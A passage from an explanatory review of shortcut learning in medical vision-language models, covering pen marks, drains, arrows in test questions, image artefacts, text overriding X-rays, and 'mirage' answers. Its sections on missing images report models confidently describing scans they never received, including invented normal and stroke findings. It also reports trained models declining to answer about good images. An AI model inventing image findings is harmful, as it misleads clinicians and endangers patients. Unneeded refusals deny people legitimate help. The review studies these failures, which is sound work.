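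That study compared patients with and without drains rather than removing drains from images, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much air had leaked. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports a gap, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The gap is avoidable, since *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a model that performed about as well on images without drains, while the other models in the comparison lost 5.3% to 8.8% of their AUC.

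Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia shortcut, but it might well miss the drain shortcut, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a common practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. To find the problem, a developer would have to score the model separately on patients with and without drains.

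Ultrasound provides the cleanest comparison. During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer freezes the picture, adds text and places calipers, which mark the two ends of a measurement. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) used 3,775 such images to train and test a network that outlines organs. They scored its outlines from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a doctor's. Digitally removing the text and calipers from the test images lowered the score by 2 points for the thigh bone, 3 for the abdomen, 4 for the cervix and 6 for the head.

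Digital removal can damage an image, so the researchers also used 110 recordings of real examinations. In each one, the sonographer added marks to a frozen picture. The anatomy stayed the same, but the network's outline changed. The average overlap between its outlines before and after the marks ranged from 82 to 95, depending on the body part. A second network, trained on images without marks, was steadier, at 95 to 99.

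Ink, drains and calipers usually appear after a clinician has found or suspected something. A model that relies on them does best on cases someone has already recognised. It does worse when its help would be most useful, in an emergency department before treatment or during a live scan before the sonographer has measured anything.

### Arrows and circles in test questions

Most of those results come from networks built for a single task, but vision-language models show signs of the same weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that score how well an X-ray matches a piece of text. All six did worse on images without chest drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, examined one of the six, MedCLIP, by training small classifiers on the output of its image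 encoder. The AUC was modestly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812). These figures are approximate because some drain labels were wrong. Three of five images the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

The tests that developers use to compare vision-language models also contain marked images. Many test images come from journals and teaching collections, where an editor has added an arrow to show readers the finding. A model can then answer correctly without locating the finding on its own.

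Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited six collections of medical multiple-choice questions, with 7,706 questions and 13,940 images in total. They used GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it to search for features that might give an answer away. The search flagged text in 5,645 images, overlays or added marks in 4,970, and treatment devices or materials in 955. These counts don't measure how often models rely on such features to answer.

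To measure the effect of these marks, the researchers removed them and asked the questions again. They identified 856 strong cases in which arrows, circles, boxes or highlights pointed directly at the finding and weren't needed to understand the question. They sampled 370 of these and edited out the marks with image software. After automated checks that each mark was gone and the medical content was intact, 200 pairs of images remained. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and judged 45 valid, with a minor concern about the other. Each of 16 model configurations then answered both versions of every question ten times.

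The table gives results for eight of them. The last column shows how many of the answers whose explanation used the mark were right with the mark and wrong without it.

| Model | Change in accuracy after removal (percentage points) | Right with the mark, wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8% |
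| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.50 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 | 13.4% |

The effects were small. GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by one answer in 2,000, and the largest drop was 75 answers in 2,000. With only 200 questions, differences of about a percentage point could easily be due to chance. A model's explanations also didn't reliably show whether its accuracy depended on the mark. The two MedGemma configurations used the mark in 41% of their explanations, yet their average accuracy rose slightly when it was removed.

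False handwritten labels, by contrast, reduced the accuracy of three models to zero in the pen-mark study. One likely reason for the difference is that a label names a finding, whereas an arrow only indicates where it is. The models could also answer many of the questions without the image, so removing the arrows made little difference. But the experiments aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues removed correct arrows and never added one that pointed to healthy tissue. Their result therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to a misplaced arrow.

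The audit provides less evidence about other marks. Wang and colleagues list calipers, brand names and projection markers (which record the direction of the X-ray beam) as possible shortcuts, but they excluded calipers from the removal experiment and didn't measure the effect of the other two. In their brand-name example, a model was asked about a foreign body in an abdominal X-ray. The object is a filter in a large vein, and the image contains the word "OPTEASE", a brand of such filters. The model answered correctly with the image and wrongly without it. Because the researchers removed the whole image, they can't separate the effect of the brand name from that of the filter's shape.

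The audit confirmed that a device gave away the answer in only nine of 1,347 candidate questions, and classed another 48 as borderline. One example asks which of five X-rays best shows a genetic disorder that weakens the bones. The correct X-ray shows a metal rod from an earlier operation. When a model received the X-rays and answer options without the question, it chose that X-ray, and its explanation mentioned the rod.

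An arrow in a test image mainly distorts the model's score. A hospital that wants software to find nodules on unmarked X-rays learns little from test questions in which the nodule is already circled. The same questions would be a fair test of software that describes a finding after a radiologist has marked it.

### Marks that a model should use

Some questions, such as "Which structure does the arrow show?", make no sense without the mark. Wang and colleagues therefore judge marks question by question, and count a mark as a shortcut only if it lets a model answer without using the skill the question is meant to measure. They treat chest tubes the same way, since recognising the tube may be the whole task.

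Side markers are the clearest everyday example of a mark that a model needs to read. On an X-ray of a single hand or knee, the letter "L" or "R" may be the surgeon's only way to tell from the image which limb it shows. On a chest X-ray, the marker helps distinguish a patient whose heart lies on the right from an image flipped by mistake. A model that ignores the marker could report the wrong side.

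Yet these metal markers also helped to identify the hospital in the pneumonia study, so they were both legitimate information and a shortcut. Projection markers can be both too. On most bedside X-rays, the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than on a standard image. A reader needs to know this before reporting an enlarged heart. But a model could use the marker as a shortcut to pneumonia, as it could the "portable" stamp. The ruler beside the mole is also useful, because it shows the lesion's size.

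A mark gives a model useful information if its link to the answer holds everywhere, but it is a shortcut if that link depends on local habits. The letter "R" means right in every hospital, and a front-to-back beam always enlarges the heart's shadow. But how often a ruler appears beside a cancer depends on who takes the photographs. Deleting every mark would remove the useful information along with the shortcut, so a developer has to check how the model uses each kind.

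Models may also benefit little from marks meant to help them. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested whether four vision-language models could tell how organs lie relative to each other in medical images, for example which of two is further left. The researchers randomly rotated and flipped the images so that models could not answer from textbook anatomy alone. All four models failed on the images without markers. Placing visual markers on the organs improved their answers only slightly, even with the type of marker that worked best for each model.

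## What does a model do when the image is degraded or missing?

Scanner faults and patients' movements can degrade an image, and a failed upload leaves no image at all. A radiologist who can't read a scan asks for a new one. A model could similarly warn that the image is unreadable or missing, but in most tests so far, models seldom did.

### Blur, noise and uneven brightness

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) used 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sections of the retina made with light. Half of each set showed disease and half were normal. The researchers used software to add weak and strong versions of five artefacts, one at a time: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. Weak artefacts partly obscured an image but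 left it readable. The researchers classed images with strong artefacts as unreadable, so the right response was a warning about image quality.

They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and two medical models, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. The table gives the average results.

| | Brain MRI (tumours) | OCT (retinal disease) | Chest X-ray (pneumonia, COVID-19) |
|---|---|---|---|
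| Accuracy on unaltered images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.34% | −9.06% | −10.46% |
| Unreadable images flagged | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

A relative fall of 10.46% from 60.4% is about six percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over it. Some individual drops were much larger. For example, weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%.

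Artefacts can imitate disease as well as hide it. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and pneumonia appears as a pale patch, so an artefact that brightens the lungs can resemble an infection. With weak artefacts, the models' sensitivity on X-rays rose while their accuracy fell, because they also reported disease in more of the healthy patients. On the MRI and OCT images, sensitivity fell. Signs of retinal disease on OCT are often small and differ little from healthy tissue, so a slight distortion can hide them.

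A few artefacts improved the results. Cropping the brain images raised the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 13.3%, to 73.9%, probably because it removed empty background and made the tumour larger in the picture. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task by 8.9%, but Cheng and colleagues suspect this was only because the model refused fewer questions. They scored refusals and warnings about image quality as wrong answers, so a model that became more cautious as the images got worse would have looked less accurate. Some of the average decline may reflect this caution, but the averages don't show how much.

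Flagging rates also varied with the type of artefact. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of the brain images with strong noise but none of those with strong rotation. Rotation changes only the orientation of the image, so a warning is less clearly the right response to it, and the average rates may make the models look somewhat worse than they were.

Real images often have several faults at once, so the researchers also tested the models on retinal photographs from a Chinese collection, some with faults that had arisen in practice. The models had to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The test used 100 clear photographs, 100 partly obscured ones and 100 that eye doctors had classed as ungradable. GPT-4o did best on the clear photographs, with 73.1% correct. Most models did worse on the partly obscured ones, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41%. But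 MedGemma flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, more than any other model. The two results may be connected, because any warning about a partly obscured photograph counted as an error. The clear and obscured photographs were also different pictures, so some of the difference in accuracy may not be due to image quality.

### Answer formats that leave no room for a warning

How often models gave warnings depended heavily on the wording of the request. Cheng and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal" with one that let the model answer freely. On one set of unreadable brain images, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 5.1% with the fixed format and 62.9% when it could answer freely. (The researchers attribute the 62.9% figure to noise in one passage and to motion in another.) The model could detect many of the faults, but the fixed format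 suppressed nearly all the warnings. The nine fixed fields in the dermatology test may have had the same effect.

Fixed formats are attractive for screening large numbers of people because software can sort one-word answers. Allowing a third answer, such as "unreadable", might restore the warnings while keeping the answers easy to sort. Cheng and colleagues also suggest assessing image quality in a separate step before diagnosis.

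Free answers also had drawbacks. GPT-4o refused more often when prompted to reason step by step. On X-rays with weak motion artefacts, its sensitivity was 80.9% with the fixed format and 33.1% with step-by-step reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, MedGemma's explanations contradicted its verdicts on 20.4% of the unaltered X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion artefacts. A contradiction can alert clinicians that something is wrong, but only if they read the explanation.

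### Tests of newer models

Most of those models date from 2024. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are still older than the models Gurram tested. The study used 24,894 multiple-choice questions covering seven types of image and 18 types of degradation. Three radiologists set two levels for each type of degradation: a mild one that left the diagnostic features intact, and a severe one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

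The average accuracy on degraded images was 58.8%, 3.6 percentage points lower than on clean ones. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, motion by 4.6, and artefacts specific to medical scanners by 5.4. Liu and colleagues point out that the everyday photographs used to train these models don't contain scanner artefacts.

Most of the loss came at the severe level, where the researchers describe a collapse, but their averages suggest a smaller drop. The average loss over both levels was 3.6 points, so even if the mild level had caused no loss, the loss at the severe level would be only about seven points.

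The models' confidence did not fall along with their accuracy. The researchers put each question to a model ten times and measured how consistent the answers were. For a question with *K* options, confidence was

*C* = 1 − *H* / log *K*,

where *H* is the entropy of the ten answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. With four options, an even split between two of them gives 0.5. Confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, and the gap grew as the images got worse. Asking again is therefore a poor way to find out whether an image was good enough, just as it failed to expose misleading text in the dermatology test.

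On 2,000 questions about images with real faults, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on those with simulated faults. This supports the ranking but not the size of the decline. The test also left out unreadable images, so it can't show whether newer models flag them more often.

A small decline in accuracy may mean that a model reads damaged images well, or that it depended little on the image in the first place. Accuracy fell least on questions about treatment, which a model can often answer from the text. The radiologists had removed questions that looked answerable without the image, but such questions are hard to recognise. Removing the image tests more directly whether a model depends on it.

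### Images that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without the images. The set, Phantom-0, covers 20 subjects in medicine and other fields. The researchers use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. They had GPT-5 check each answer for signs of uncertainty or mention of the missing image, and counted the answers with neither.

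All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such confident descriptions in more than 60% of cases on average. A routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The models noticed the missing image more often on the companies' own chat pages than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of this advantage. A hospital program could easily add such a line even when the upload fails.

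The invented findings were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described an acute stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro about each of five kinds of missing image 200 times to see which diagnoses were most common. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The researchers tested only one model, and they told it that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis.

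An invented normal result, like GPT-5's chest X-ray report, may be more dangerous than an invented heart attack. A doctor told of a heart attack would probably check the recording and find the mistake, but a normal result gives nobody a reason to open the file.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by the way developers train the models. Training examples normally pair each question with the right image, so a model gets no practice in declining. Ignoring the image may also cost it little. If *Q* is the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, the best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by

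*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the training questions asking "Is there a fracture?" have the answer "yes". Reading the images perfectly would then add at most 0.29 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The same account would explain the excess of disease, since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

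### What a benchmark score says about reading images

A model that describes missing images may also answer benchmark questions without them. Asadi and colleagues measure this with the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% without them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, is 71%. The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

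The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random without the images would get 20% right. If it scored 61.5% with them, its mirage score would be 33%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The gain in accuracy from having the images, about 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, is easier to interpret.

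The researchers then trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it did better than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The program could beat the radiologists without seeing the images only by learning patterns in the questions and answer options. For example, a question that asks where a patient's effusion is reveals that there is one. The radiologists, unlike the program, had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that beating radiologists on this benchmark doesn't require the ability to read an X-ray, and it is not evidence that the program could diagnose a patient. A developer who reports beating radiologists on the benchmark should therefore also report the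 score without images.

How much the image contributes depends heavily on the questions. In an exploratory test, Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten sets of questions with and without images. The table shows average accuracy on the five medical and microscopy sets whose image source is clear.

| Questions | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
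| MedXpertQA-MM (medical examination cases) | 41% | 43% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28% | 46% |
| A smaller set on chest X-rays | 31% | 67% |

GPT-5.5 contributes little to these averages because it returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. The averages still show that a high score on the examination cases is almost no evidence of a model's ability to read images, while the smaller chest X-ray set is much more informative.

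### Answers given when the image is present

A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. A patient's fever and cough may suggest pneumonia, for example, and the X-ray may then confirm it. Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images. The last row of the table is evidence that they do use them, as is Gurram's experiment, in which models reported far fewer lesions after the lesions were erased. The mirage study does show that a correct answer with a convincing description doesn't prove the model used the image.

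In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in answers given with an image. They ran open models on the same questions with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. On radiology questions, a basic probe was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

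The labels only roughly indicate whether the model used the image. A model that expects pneumonia from the question and then correctly finds it on the X-ray could give the same answer with and without the image, and that answer would be labeled mirage-like. The probes therefore show that the model's internal states differ between the two groups of answers, but not that the model ignored the image in either group.

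Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Removing clues from benchmark questions would help only with the first. They have not tested this hypothesis by intervening in the models.

### B-Clean and its limits

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method to make existing benchmarks fairer. First, every model in the comparison answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and test the models on the remainder with images. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's question patterns and delete the questions it gets right.

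Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess without it. This check misses some of the questions that a model can answer from text. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the comparison when the prompt mentioned the missing image and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without comment. A test for such questions therefore must not tell the model that the image is missing.

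B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks, and most scores fell sharply. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The model rankings changed on two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. They ended up no more than two points apart on either one, so the change may be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA, and luck could account for much of that removal. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to the answers from their five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing. It flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions,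 where lucky guesses are rare.

The method also tends to keep questions with misleading text, because it removes any question that at least one model answered correctly without the image. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The low score doesn't show that the model gained nothing from the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

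### Training a model to decline

Cleaning a benchmark doesn't change how a model behaves when an upload fails. Ahmed and colleagues tried to change that behavior by training ten open models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. They showed the models each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind.

Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45% to 88% of the test cases with a blank or wrong image. After training, they did so in 3% to 18%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the automatic judge counted more such answers than human reviewers did. The training also made one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much less sensitive to the answer format. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's rate from 45% to 90%, but the trained model's only from 14% to 16%.

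A drawback was that the models sometimes declined to answer about a good image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this in 2.6% of cases before training and in an average of 14.8% afterwards, with a range of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

Wrong images of the right type remained the hardest to catch. The same model's mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 38% to 24% on wrong images of the right type. Human reviewers also found these difficult, and two reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases. If the question is only whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, another patient's chest X-ray looks valid. The software has to catch that mistake by comparing the patient's identity in the image file with the identity in the record.

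## Why does text outweigh the picture?

Vision-language models can copy a false pen note or describe an X-ray they never received. In both cases, they take their answers mainly from words. Researchers have traced this to training, which rewards models for reading printed words and gives them strong expectations about what an image will show. A simpler explanation is that many models read medical images poorly, so the text is often the better evidence.

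### What training rewards

Many vision-language models use a CLIP-style image encoder. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it on pairs of images and captions from the web. For each batch of pairs, training adjusts the network so that matching images and captions score higher than mismatched ones. If a photograph of a bottle labelled "ibuprofen" has the caption "ibuprofen tablets", the network can match the two by reading the label, without learning what tablets look like.

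*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such a match is possible. The researchers ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection that developers have used to train many such models. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near matches to allow for misread letters.

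The researchers then trained new CLIP models on selected parts of the collection. Models trained on captions that repeated the words printed in the images became good at reading, but lost most of their ability to match images to descriptions in other tests. This is fairly direct evidence that models learn to favor text over the picture because of the captions they are trained on.

The collection's filter also favoured images whose writing matched their captions, which made them more likely to enter the training data for the next model. The makers had kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above a threshold. When the researchers erased the writing from images, CLIP's average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they erased randomly chosen areas of similar shape.

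The language model contributes a preference of its own. Developers usually train it on huge amounts of text before they connect it to an image encoder. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, argue from a theoretical analysis that this imbalance may cause what they call "blind faith in text". They gave ten models questions about pictures, each with a true, false or irrelevant description. They then looked at the cases where a model's answer from the text alone differed from its answer from the image alone, and calculated

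text preference ratio = answers that followed the text / (answers that followed the text + answers that followed the image).

With false descriptions of everyday photographs, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. A version of LLaVA-NeXT almost five times as large still had a ratio of 68%. On mathematical questions about figures, GPT-4o's ratio rose to 49% and Claude Sonnet's to 29%, which suggests that models rely more on text when the picture is harder to interpret.

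Placing the text before the image strengthened the preference for text, and instructions to focus on the image weakened it only slightly. Further training on examples with added text of all three kinds reduced it more, but this doesn't prove that the original imbalance caused the preference.

The same pattern appeared early in medicine. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) reports tests of several models on 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy rose steadily with the amount of informative text, but human accuracy did not. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis made the models fail many cases they had solved from the image alone.

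### When the report contradicts the X-ray

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models handle conflicts between chest X-rays and the accompanying text. The 1,000 cases came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and radiology reports. Half had exactly one of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and half were normal. The models classified each case as normal or abnormal. To create a conflict, the researchers replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

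| Model | Text and X-ray agree | Conflicting text | Conflicting X-ray | Text alone | X-ray alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

Training on medical data did not prevent MedGemma from giving text more weight than images. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 28% with conflicting text, but only to 72% with a conflicting X-ray.

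The two conflict columns measure nearly the same thing. In both, a model receives an X-ray and a text that disagree, and only the scoring differs. The researchers counted the answer that fitted the X-ray as correct when they had swapped the text, and the answer that fitted the text as correct when they had swapped the X-ray. GPT-5's scores of 18% and 82% therefore both mean that it followed the text in about 82% of conflicts. A model that ignored the X-ray and read the text as well as GPT-5 did would have scored 17% and 83%.

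Restrepo and colleagues also report a negative flip rate, which measures how often a change in the input turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their methods section defines it as

negative flip rate = cases right before the change and wrong after it / cases right before the change.

The published figures do not fit this definition. GPT-5 was right in about 830 of the 1,000 cases before the text changed and in about 180 afterwards. Even if all 180 were among the original 830, 650 right answers became wrong. The rate should therefore be at least 78% (650/830), but the reported rate is 61.9%.

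The published rates understate the effect, probably because of the denominator. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same method, divided by all cases, including those the model had got wrong from the start. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would explain the newer figures for Gemini 3 Pro (66.0%, where the minimum would be 66%) and Qwen2-VL (62.1%, minimum 61%), but GPT-5's figure would still be slightly below its minimum of 65%. Whatever the cause, the accuracies imply that conflicting text overturned at least 78% of GPT-5's right answers and about 80% or more of Gemini 3 Pro's.

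### Old reports about other parts of the body

Hospital software may add a patient's old records to the prompt automatically. To test the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each case: a brain MRI, a CT scan of the abdomen, an ultrasound of the wrist, an X-ray of the knee and an earlier chest X-ray. The invented reports always described normal results when the current X-ray was abnormal, and disease when it was normal.

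The leading models lost little accuracy. With five reports, GPT-5 fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. Weaker models lost much more. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, and Janus-Pro, another small open model, from 70% to as low as 53%. The older version of MedGemma lost less than its successor, falling from 84% to 80%.

Four of these reports are irrelevant, but the fifth, a normal chest X-ray result from six months ago, is not. Radiologists routinely compare a chest X-ray with earlier ones, although an earlier normal result doesn't rule out disease today. The prompt also still included the current text, which agreed with the current X-ray, so GPT-5 could do well by choosing the right text without relying on the image. The leading models can evidently ignore a report about a knee, but a false report about the correct organ still misled them.

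### Was the answer already in the text?

The correct answers in this dataset come from the radiologists' reports. Software called CheXpert searched each report for findings and turned them into labels, and the researchers scored the models against those labels. If the models saw the same reports, the text alone contained most of the correct answers.

The 2026 study is unclear about what the text contained. One passage describes it as a report of the radiological findings, and another describes it as the reason for the examination or the patient's history. Restrepo and colleagues put the radiology reports into the prompt in 2025. They probably did so again in 2026, since the reason for an examination (such as "cough") seldom reveals the result.

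A later test shows how much the kind of text matters. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked models to choose the main finding on a chest X-ray from 12 options. GPT-5.5 was right in 30% of cases with the X-ray alone, 37% when it also had the real reason for the examination, and 71% when it had a note based on the current report.

If the models did see the reports, GPT-5's 83% with text alone mostly measures reading comprehension. It isn't evidence that X-rays add little to a diagnosis, since the radiologist who wrote the report had looked at the X-ray. The conflict result is more reliable because, when the researchers swapped the text, the correct answer was still the label of the X-ray shown to the model, and that label came from the X-ray's own report.

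Following the text was also reasonable, because GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the X-ray. If the two kinds of error are independent, the formula for unequal sources gives the X-ray reading a 29% chance of being correct when it disagrees with the text.

### Conflicts checked by a radiologist

Lee and colleagues avoided much of the problem with the labels by having a radiologist check the main finding on each of their 240 X-rays. The radiologist corrected the original label in 26 cases (10.8%), then rewrote the accompanying texts to suggest a specific wrong finding, leaving details such as location and severity unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also added misleading images. They counted only cases that a model had got right from the X-ray alone. The table gives averages for ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

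| Misleading addition | Right answers that became wrong | Share of those errors that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Another patient's X-ray, presented as an earlier one | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing away from the finding | 61.7% | 16.5% |

False text steered the models to a particular wrong answer. Misleading images also changed many answers, but those errors were scattered across the wrong options. If a model had picked at random among the 11 wrong options, about 9% of its errors would have matched the suggested answer.

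The last row shows the effect of a misplaced arrow, which the experiment on removing arrows from test questions did not settle. An arrow pointing at the true finding also turned 42.4% of right answers into wrong ones, so much of the damage may come from visibly changing the image at all, rather than from where the arrow points.

The models were weak at the basic task, which limits what all these figures can show. They identified the finding from the X-ray alone in only 8% to 36% of cases, and random guessing would give 8%. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which change easily. The gap between text and images remained about as large when the researchers left out the weakest models. But a model that recognises so few findings may also miss the false one in the other patient's X-ray, and then the image cannot steer it towards that finding.

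The wording of the instruction mattered more in Lee and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5 than in most earlier tests. Restrepo and colleagues had found that telling models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference. Lee and colleagues tried two instructions on 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had got right from the X-ray alone. Naming the image as the main evidence again changed little, but telling the model to prefer the image whenever the text disagreed with it reduced the errors caused by false notes from 56 cases to 30. In at least some of the corrected cases, the text had overridden usable evidence from the image. The researchers didn't check whether the same instruction also made GPT-5.5 ignore correct notes.

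### How much is due to poor image reading?

One way to study why text outweighs the picture is to test models without a report. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a named finding was present. They then swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label and repeated the question. A system that read every X-ray correctly would change every answer.

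Three of the vision-language models changed 48% to 54% of their right answers. A simple classifier that received the X-ray and no text changed only 59.5% of its right answers. Text could not have influenced the classifier, so its shortfall of about 40 percentage points came from misreading X-rays. The three models fell short by only 6 to 11 points more, so poor image reading could account for most of their failure to change their answers.

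Two other vision-language models behaved differently. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the X-ray was swapped for one with the same label as when it was swapped for one with the opposite label. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received only the questions, scored 55.3%, higher than either.

A question alone can also create an expectation. That language model answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. On a set of X-rays where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than the vision-language models that made real use of the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

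### Switching off the heads that read

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *Dyslexify* examines what happens inside CLIP models, which choose the description that best fits an image, when a false word is written on the image. In the image encoder, attention heads pass information from the image patches to a summary token, which the model compares with the possible descriptions.

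To find where the encoder registers writing, the researchers printed a wrong word, such as "banana", on each of a large set of photographs. They trained two probes on the summary token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, until the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

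The next step was to find the heads responsible. The researchers added writing to the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured where each head directed its attention. For each photograph, they calculated the share of a head's attention to image patches that fell on patches with writing, and then added up the shares:

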